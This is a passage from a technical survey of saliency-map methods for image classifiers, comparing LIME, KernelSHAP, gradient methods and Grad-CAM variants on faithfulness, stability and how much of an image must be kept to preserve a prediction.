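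The surrogate fit also falls. With equal weights, R² is p / (2^p − 1), which is 0.67 for two superpixels, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five. The ranking is still perfect, because the superpixels that contain the shape all tie for first place and the rest score zero. Rejecting explanations with an R² of 0.16 would therefore discard a correct map here. However, the map doesn't show that all five superpixels are needed together, because a detector that returns 1 if at least one of the five is visible has the same coefficients and the same R².

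Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice, though it comes from tabular data rather than images. In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang trained small neural networks on credit records. Each network consists of many linear pieces whose exact weights are known. LIME and KernelSHAP matched those weights less closely as the number of pieces grew. With 634 pieces, on average fewer than one of the top five features had the right rank. Part of this gap may arise because the methods measure different things, since the exact weights hold only for one piece, while both surrogates average over larger changes.

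### Samples and repeated runs

The results for the shape detector assume a large number of altered copies. If the shape spans ten superpixels, only one random copy in 1,024 shows all ten, so a default run of 1,000 contains about one such copy, and more than a third of runs contain none. When a run contains only one, about half of the irrelevant superpixels are also visible in that copy, so the regression has very little information to distinguish them from the ten that matter.

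Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. The number of copies needed to guarantee this rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. This worst-case bound is far too pessimistic to use for planning, but finer segmentations do need more copies. KernelSHAP also needs more model outputs as the number of features grows. On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues found that it needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model outputs to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Sampling each set of features together with its complement cut this to between 250 and 1,000. Their photographs had more features than the tables, with 196 patches each.

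The most visible sign of too few samples is that a second run on the same image and classifier gives a different map. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured this for several ways of dividing an image into regions. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories it often confuses. They made altered copies of each image by blacking out regions, varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000, and fitted a linear surrogate with no complexity penalty.

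The study compared two common superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with divisions suited to documents: the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a regular grid, or a combination of the two. Consistency is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Division of the page | Consistency | R² | Insertion score |
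|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes, rest cut by a 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes, rest cut by a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Consistency depended heavily on the number of regions. The 16-cell grid was the most stable, and adding ever finer grids to the text boxes made the maps less stable than SLIC's. This should carry over to photographs, because a regression with more coefficients needs more data.

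The table also supports the lesson of the toy classifier. The text boxes with the rest of the page as one region have the highest R² but the second-worst insertion score. This may be because switching off that one region blackens most of the page and changes the output a great deal, so its coefficient can account for much of the variation without helping to rank the text. Quickshift also has a better R² than SLIC but a much worse insertion score. Some of the differences in R² may not mean much, however, because each division produces its own altered copies, so the surrogates are fitted to different data. And if the researchers computed R² on the copies used for fitting, extra coefficients would raise it even when they captured only noise. That could explain why the finest grid has a slightly higher R² than the 10 × 10 grid but lower consistency.

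### Regions that cut across the evidence

LIME scores only the regions it is given, so a small detail that matters has no score of its own if it shares a superpixel with a large area that doesn't matter. If the boundaries split one object into many pieces, each piece gets a fraction of the credit, as with the shape detector.

Scanned documents are a good test because many pages in RVL-CDIP carry category-specific identification codes, which earlier studies found classifiers use as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five on only five of those 15 pages. Its average rank on the other ten was about 39, so someone looking at the SLIC maps would have missed the shortcut on most of these pages. The count is a little one-sided because the researchers chose the 15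 pages by the text-box result and did not report a similar search starting from the SLIC results.

The text boxes in documents have no obvious equivalent in photographs, and SLIC and quickshift were designed for natural images, where patches of similar colour correspond better to objects. The size of the effect on documents therefore doesn't indicate its size on photographs. But earlier work found signs of the same problem. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried four superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME marked varied strongly with the algorithm. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. As with the pointing game, agreement with a person doesn't make Compact-Watershed more faithful.

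*LIMEcraft* (2021) reported that superpixels work badly when one object partly hides another or when the image is noisy, since noise can produce regions of very different sizes. It let users draw the regions themselves, with an algorithm subdividing them further. This helps a user who already suspects a particular detail, but a shortcut that nobody has thought of may still go unnoticed inside a larger region.

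Some evidence is not confined to particular regions of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone extends across the whole image, so no choice of visible and covered patches can express the reason for the label.

### How many regions to show

A surrogate ranks superpixels, but someone has to choose how many to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for their photographs and left other values to future work, while the usual display shows five. As with the min classifier, a fixed number can be too small even when the scores are correct. A shape detector that needs six superpixels will always fail with the default of five, however many copies LIME uses. Five superpixels can also cover very different shares of two photographs, because quickshift produces patches of unequal size.

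The number of patches needed to preserve the prediction also depends on the competing classes. One photograph in the 2016 paper includes a dog and an acoustic guitar. The Inception network gave it a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explains each class with a separate surrogate, and the one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Keeping only those patches covers the dog, which weakens "Labrador", but a fretboard is also good evidence for an acoustic guitar. Whether the prediction stays the same depends on how much each guitar class loses, and the map for "electric guitar" doesn't show the effect on "acoustic guitar".

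### A tree in place of the linear model

*LIMEtree* (2020) addressed both the interactions and the separate surrogates by replacing the linear model with a regression tree. Each split in the tree tests whether a superpixel is visible, and each leaf holds predicted probabilities for several classes. The tree therefore predicts which of these classes is most probable for a given set of visible superpixels.

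The tree for the max classifier first tests whether the first ear is visible and returns "dog" if it is. Otherwise, it tests the second ear and returns "dog" if that one is visible and "not dog" if it isn't. The tree for the min classifier also needs only two tests, but it returns "dog" only if both ears are visible. The trees show this difference, which the linear coefficients concealed. Six leaves are enough to reproduce every score of either classifier exactly.

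*LIMEtree* guarantees a perfect match on the altered copies if the tree has one leaf for each of the 2^d combinations of d regions and each combination always produces the same image, which a random fill would prevent. If these conditions hold and the preservation test uses the same regions and fill, the keep-only image is one of the combinations, so the tree shows without error whether the prediction is preserved.

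The guarantee requires 1,024 runs of the classifier for ten regions, about as many as LIME uses by default, but over a million for 20 regions and an infeasible number for 100. A smaller tree is again only an approximation, with no guarantee for the particular image being tested. Dividing a photograph into just ten regions of similar size makes the guarantee feasible, but the smallest explanation the tree can give then covers about a tenth of the picture.

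## Gradient-based saliency maps

LIME and KernelSHAP run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times to explain one photograph. Gradient-based methods need only one to a few dozen runs because they compute gradients through the network. However, most of them measure how the class score responds to very small changes in the image, while the keep-only test makes a very large change.

### From a derivative to a map

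The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score S with respect to each input number:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If one pixel's red value has a gradient of 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Software computes all 150,528 derivatives in one backward pass, working from the score back through the layers to the pixels. A pixel has a high saliency value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot, which doesn't mean that its present colour supports the label.

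Input × gradient takes the present colour into account:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the score, so each product is exactly its input's contribution. In a deep network, they need not add up to the score. The product is always zero when the input value is zero, so after normalisation a pixel of exactly the average colour is always given zero importance.

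Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image x̄, often all zeros, to the photograph:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a black reference, the path is a series of copies of the image, going from black to full brightness. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so they divide the difference in S between the image and the reference among the pixels. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps.

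SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the photograph, each with different random noise g_i:

E(x) = (1/N) Σ_i ∂S(x + g_i)/∂x

A pixel scores highly if the network is sensitive to it across a whole neighbourhood of similar images.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many image networks use the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. If R is the gradient that arrives at a ReLU from above and a is the ReLU's input, the method sends back

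R if R > 0 and a > 0, and 0 otherwise

Guided backpropagation maps look crisp, but they are not derivatives of the class score, because the ordinary derivative has only the condition on a. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical.

They introduced Grad-CAM to get maps that differ between classes. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture each learned feature appears. For feature map A^k with Z cells,

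α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k )

The weight α_k is the average gradient over the feature map, and the final ReLU removes areas that count against the class. An area scores high when features the class depends on are strongly present there.

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so Grad-CAM produces 49 scores. Here is an invented result for a springer whose head is above the centre:

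| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. The 9 belongs to pixel rows 65 to 96 and columns 97 to 128. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between the centres of neighbouring cells, so the score rises by 0.0625 per pixel from the 7 to the 9. The enlarged map has 50,176 scores but no more information than the original 49. Finer grids have the same limitation. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used a 14 × 14 grid and could locate the region of the hand that mattered, but not the edges of individual fingers.

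### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for the very evidence that produced the label. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. We can think of x as the amount of visible fur and f as a fur detector that has reached its maximum. At x = 2, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Score for x |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 |
| Input × gradient | 2 × 0 = 0 |
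| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Actual effect of removing x | f(2) − f(0) = 1 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1. SmoothGrad gives a value near zero because only about 2% of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is not zero.

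The plain gradient is correctly zero, since slightly more or less fur doesn't change the detector's output. But a ranking based on it puts the fur at the bottom, so the keep-only test covers the fur and the output drops to 0. Guided backpropagation also fails at x = 0.5, where the function is still rising with a slope of 1, because it discards the gradient of −1 that arrives at the ReLU. It can therefore miss evidence that works by switching something else off.

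Softmax also saturates. The derivative of a probability P with respect to its own class score is P(1 − P), which falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.01 at P = 0.99. Grad-CAM avoids this by differentiating the score before softmax.

Integrated gradients handles saturation, but its map can still fail the keep-only test, as it does for the min version of the toy dog classifier, which needs both ears. With one ear at full strength and the other at 0.95, integrated gradients from an empty picture gives the faded ear 0.57, the collar 0.1 and the strong ear 0. The strong ear gets 0 because the path brightens both ears together, so the faded one always sets the minimum. The scores add up to 0.67, the difference between the full picture's 0.87 and the empty picture's 0.2. But the two highest-scoring parts are the faded ear and the collar, as with the plain gradient, so the map fails the test in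 the same way. Shapley values, which uncover the parts one at a time, give each ear 0.285 and so rank both above the collar. The two ears alone score 0.77, which is enough for "dog".

### Sensitivity and evidence

Even without saturation, the pixels a network is sensitive to may not be the ones that contain the evidence. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a version of the keep-only test. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and made two datasets, one showing only the highest-ranked pixels and the other only the lowest-ranked. They then trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

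It did for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, at every share of visible pixels below 100%. Across all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradients of normally trained networks sometimes failed badly. Gradients did reasonably well for networks trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes (adversarial training). Because the new networks learn from masked images, these results measure how much information the pixels contain, which may differ from the information the original network used.

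BlockMNIST provides more direct evidence because the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image contains a block with a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and a block with a meaningless square pattern, stacked in random order. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the meaningless block feature leakage, because the gradient is marking a place where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this occurs in a simplified version of the dataset.

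A gradient can still describe the network accurately when there is feature leakage. A digit can appear in either block, so the network has to respond to both, and drawing a few strokes over the meaningless pattern might well change the score. In that case, the map correctly shows the network's sensitivity but misidentifies the evidence in this image. In the keep-only test, the pattern takes up part of the kept region but contributes nothing to the label.

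### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

A saliency map that depends on what a network has learned should change when the network's weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of 17 blocks one after another, starting at the output, and compared the new map with the original at every stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, even when all the weights were random.

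The results for input × gradient and integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After several blocks had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking by magnitude was similar, because both methods multiply by the image itself. But the signs changed almost at once, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. Someone who looks only at magnitudes could easily mistake the map of a partly randomised network for a real explanation.

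The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

Such edges can arise in a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a flat area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

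Later studies have questioned how much this test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct map and a random network's map may both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network and both photographs on a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

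Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomised one layer at a time in five networks, using 900 ImageNet images. All seven methods they tested passed, including guided backpropagation and LIME, but the pass mark was low because any similarity below 0.99, where 1 means identical, counted as a change. They also report that the 2018 study used a flawed implementation of guided backpropagation. LIME got the highest possible sensitivity score on ResNet-50, but its maps also vary between runs on an unchanged network, so some of that sensitivity may be sampling noise.

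In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic objection that the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Pure noise does extremely well on it, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower ones are still intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, for instance, the layers above cannot respond to it either. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, because the network's shortcut connections carry information past the random weights.

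Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers randomised weights, but substantially better when they replaced image patches with blurred ones. A poor result on randomised weights therefore doesn't reliably predict that a method will fail the keep-only test.

Random weights are still a useful control in particular applications. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, uses randomised networks to check whether differences between maps depend on learned weights. It also uses a simple filter that marks small, conspicuous spots without a classifier. In the sign-language study, randomising the top of the network made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, so that recogniser's maps did depend on its training.

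### Areas that Grad-CAM marks but the network does not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, which causes errors if a feature affects the class score differently in different places. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, top and bottom, and both have a value of 3. The final layer multiplies the top by 1 and the bottom by −0.5, so the class score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, 0.25, as the weight, so both cells get 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The bottom cell looks as important as the top one, although it lowered the score.

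Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to leave out the averaging:

map = ReLU( Σ_k ∂S/∂A^k ⊙ A^k )

In the example, the top gets 3 and the bottom gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Before the ReLU, the cell values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single fully connected layer, with its own weight for every cell, follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM marks only locations that raised the score. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers.

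Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer of many common networks, including GoogLeNet, DenseNets and ResNets such as the standard ResNet-50. These networks average each feature map before the final layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a given feature map. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to get different maps.

On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the locations used by the modified ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's maps define those locations, so its own distance was 0 in every class, and Grad-CAM's figures measure how much the two methods disagree. Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps, and for 16 of the 20 classes they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be the larger one.

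In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature maps to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, therefore cannot affect the prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

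They then made 200 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. Half of the images combined ImageNet photographs, and the other half came from an image generator. For each map, they divided its magnitude in the invisible part by its magnitude over the whole image, where magnitude is the square root of the sum of squared scores. On the combined photographs, the averages were:

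| Method | Invisible part, % |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 |

A uniform map would score 49%, because the measure uses a square root. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less weight on the invisible part than a uniform map would, though the correct amount is zero. EigenCAM does slightly worse than the uniform map.

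The paper also proves that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not black, even in an area the network cannot use. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the final ReLU never returns a negative value, so the expected score is positive as long as the weighted sum is sometimes positive.

HiResCAM's result is perfect, but its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% is invisible to the classifier. Each cell of the last layer responds to an area much larger than its own square, so pixels well below the visible cells can still affect them, and enlarging the grid of cells hides this influence.

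In the keep-only test, including pixels the classifier doesn't use does no harm by itself. But if the test keeps a fixed share of the image, such as a quarter, those pixels leave less room for the ones that matter. If the map is instead cut at a score threshold, it may pass because its highlighted area is larger than necessary.

### When a cleaner map is less faithful

Plain gradient maps look grainy, and several methods produce smoother ones. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much this smoothing changes the map. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine grain at high ones. The researchers replaced the scores in a map with their ranks, calculated the share of the map's power S(ω) at each frequency ω, and took the average:

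EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

The expected frequency of a saliency map is the average of its frequencies, weighted by each one's share of the power. Lower values mean smoother maps. For example, a map with 80% of its power at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 2.8.

Their definition of faithfulness starts from the idea that a smoothed map is the gradient of a different function. SmoothGrad's map, for example, is the exact gradient of a network whose output is averaged over noisy copies. With f for the original network and f̃ for this implicit surrogate, the explanation gap is

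G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

For most methods the surrogate is not available, so the researchers used the change in expected frequency as a stand-in:

ΔEF = | EF(plain gradient) − EF(method) |

They also looked for the source of the grain and traced part of it to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. They replaced it with a rounded version, SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(a) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βa))

This function gets closer to ReLU as β increases. The researchers trained simple convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten random starts for each dataset. On average, the expected frequency rose with β on every dataset, as their theory predicted. Network depth had little effect, but batch normalisation made the gradients considerably grainier.

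The paper compares the methods using averages over 1,000 images. Its table gives the expected frequency, with the gap in brackets, and all values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Imagenette, ReLU | Imagenette, SoftPlus (β = 0.9) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
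| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | undefined |

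Grad-CAM has by far the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. Some of this gap comes from the method itself, since a map enlarged from a coarse grid has hardly any fine detail. On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad's gap is slightly larger than Grad-CAM's. The paper gives 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but this must be a misprint for 0.133, because the gap of 0.130 is the difference between 0.263 and 0.133.

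The SoftPlus network has a smoother plain gradient than any method achieved on the ReLU network, with no gap. But it is a different network, so this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU classifier. Smoother networks can also be less accurate, as they were on validation images when the researchers let training run to the end. A smoother activation function doesn't always give a smoother map either. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the gradient was slightly grainier with GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, than with ReLU.

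Smoothing can make a saliency map less faithful because some of the apparent noise reflects the network's actual sensitivity to the pixels. If the score rises steeply with one pixel's value in the original image but falls just as steeply at slightly higher values, SmoothGrad averages the two slopes to nearly zero. The map looks cleaner, but it no longer shows a pixel to which the score is highly sensitive.

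However, the explanation gap measures faithfulness to the plain gradient, which has a gap of zero by definition. The plain gradient of 0 on the saturated fur detector would therefore count as perfectly faithful, even though removing the fur completely changes the detector's output. The stand-in ΔEF is cruder still, because it compares how much detail the maps contain but not where that detail is, so a map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency. A smoothed gradient may even be a better guide to the effect of a large change, such as covering most of a photograph, because small fluctuations in the output hardly matter over such a distance.

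A map can also cover too little of the image to preserve the prediction. In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. When only the Grad-CAM++ region was visible, the network's confidence dropped by an average of 97.4% over 200 test images. The paper concludes that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the broader maps describe it better. That is plausible, but broader maps have an advantage in this test because they keep more of the image.

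Changing how the network is trained can also produce cleaner maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input is noisy, but sometimes brittle. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during this training made the saliency maps more coherent. As with SoftPlus, the cleaner maps describe a different network from the original.

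### Surrogates and gradients compared

The two families differ in what they need and in what their scores mean:

| | LIME and KernelSHAP | Pixel-level gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs only | Weights and architecture | Weights and a convolutional layer |
| Unit of explanation | Superpixel or patch | One colour value of one pixel | Cell of a coarse grid |
| Cost per photograph | Many forward passes, 1,000 for LIME by default | One forward and one backward pass; dozens for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | One forward and part of a backward pass |
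| Dense or sparse | One score per region; the original LIME limits how many can be non-zero | Dense | Broad areas, with zeros where the ReLU cuts off |
| What a score measures | Average effect of showing a region in partly covered copies | Effect of a tiny change, or a share of the difference from a reference image | Presence of features that matter for the class |

The choice of method often depends on access to the classifier. Someone who can only send photographs to an online classifier and read the answers cannot compute a gradient. With full access, gradients take much less computation than the alternatives, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends them for quick inspection and debugging.

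Some methods, such as Score-CAM, combine the two approaches. Score-CAM uses Grad-CAM's feature maps but finds their weights by masking the photograph with each map and running the classifier again. On a ResNet-50 this takes 2,048 forward passes, about twice as many as LIME's default. Score-CAM does not need gradients, but it still gives each feature map one weight for the whole picture, so it also marked the invisible part of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' images.

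Whether an explanation selects regions or individual pixels matters most for the keep-only test. LIME's top superpixels and Grad-CAM's top cells are whole pieces of the picture, such as an ear or a patch of coat. The top 10% of pixels in a grainy gradient map may be thousands of separate dots, each surrounded by fill. A dot preserves a colour but almost no texture or outline, so the classifier receives a very different picture even if the kept area is the same. Adding up the gradient scores within each superpixel before applying the threshold avoids the dots, but the result then also depends on how the superpixel algorithm divides the photograph.

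## How much of the image must be kept

How much of a photograph an explanation must keep to preserve the prediction depends on what units the method selects and how well it ranks them.

### Sparse maps and small kept regions

A map is sparse if most of its scores are zero, and a kept region is sparse if it covers a small share of the image. Neither implies the other. A plain gradient map has a non-zero score for almost every pixel, but the top-scoring 3% of pixels might be enough to keep the label. A LIME display of five out of 100 superpixels is very sparse, but it doesn't show which ones to add if five are too few.

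The keep-only test depends on the kept region, and the unit sets a lower limit on its size. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Unit | Pixels per unit | Share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 0.002% |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 256 | 0.5% |
| Superpixel, 100 per photograph | about 500 | about 1% |
| Superpixel, 50 per photograph | about 1,000 | about 2% |
| Grad-CAM cell in a ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 2% |

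Suppose an eye of 12 by 12 pixels is enough for the classifier to predict the label. A pixel-level map can keep only the eye, which is 0.3% of the photograph. A method that scores patches has to keep at least 0.5%, or 2% if the eye lies where four patches meet.

Researchers often use pixel scores to choose which superpixels to keep, and the rule they use affects the result. The code that Alkhatib and Lowry published keeps a superpixel if at least 100 of its pixels score above the threshold. In a photograph with 50 superpixels of about 1,000 pixels each, the top 5% of pixels fill two or three superpixels if they lie close together, and the rule keeps about 6% of the photograph. If they are scattered evenly, each superpixel contains about 50 of them, and the rule keeps nothing. Lowering the threshold to include the top 15% puts about 150 in each superpixel, and the rule keeps the whole photograph.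 As the threshold falls, the region kept from a grainy map can therefore go from empty to the whole photograph with few intermediate sizes.

### An early comparison on digits and small photographs

In 2021, Panda and colleagues published one of the earlier comparisons of preservation rates. They compared plain saliency and Grad-CAM, which are gradient-based, with L2X and their own method, which also trains a network to select patches. For each gradient-based map, they averaged the scores within patches of 4 by 4 pixels, kept the highest-scoring patches and set the rest to zero. They used only two classes from each dataset: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, T-shirts and shoes from Fashion-MNIST, and birds and trucks from CIFAR-10.

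| Images and visible share | Saliency | Grad-CAM | L2X | Panda and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 of 49 patches (8%) | 0.868 | 0.804 | 0.942 | 0.953 |
| Digits, 8 of 49 patches (16%) | 0.958 | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| Clothing, 4 of 49 patches (8%) | 0.558 | 0.589 | 0.885 | 0.910 |
| Clothing, 8 of 49 patches (16%) | 0.927 | 0.679 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| Colour photographs, 20% | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
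| Colour photographs, 40% | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.780 |

Even with 40% of the pixels visible, the saliency maps did little better on the colour photographs than chance, which is about 0.5 with two classes. At that size, their top patches were no better than the same number of random patches, and made the class 0.005 less probable on average.

The comparison between digits and colour photographs changes several things at once, so it doesn't establish that explanations which work on digits fail on colour photographs. The zero fill suits digits better, and the networks differ. The digit classifier was 99.7% accurate and the photograph classifier 94%, and the photograph classifier may also tolerate covered patches less well. Even the selector that Panda and colleagues trained for the task preserved only 78% of the photograph labels at 40%, so the saliency maps can't account for all of the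 low scores. The clothing images suggest that colour isn't the main factor either, since they are greyscale and their classifier was 99.9% accurate, yet saliency scored only 0.558 with four patches visible.

With only two classes, the classifier also needs just enough of a bird image to distinguish it from a truck. The study is useful as history, but it provides little evidence of how much of an ordinary photograph a modern classifier needs.

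### One threshold for a whole dataset

Alkhatib and Lowry fixed the preservation rate in advance and measured how much of the image each explanation had to keep to reach it. They borrowed the idea from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each image in a calibration set, keep the top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on up to 99%. Record σ_i, the highest score threshold at which the classifier returns its original label.
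2. Choose one threshold σ_ε that is low enough for the desired share of calibration images.
3. For a new image, keep everything that scores at least σ_ε.

With k calibration images and an accepted error rate ε,

σ_ε = the largest σ for which (number of images with σ_i ≥ σ, plus 1) / (k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

Imagenette had 2,924 calibration images. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.05, so at least 2,778 of those images must have a σ_i at or above the common threshold.

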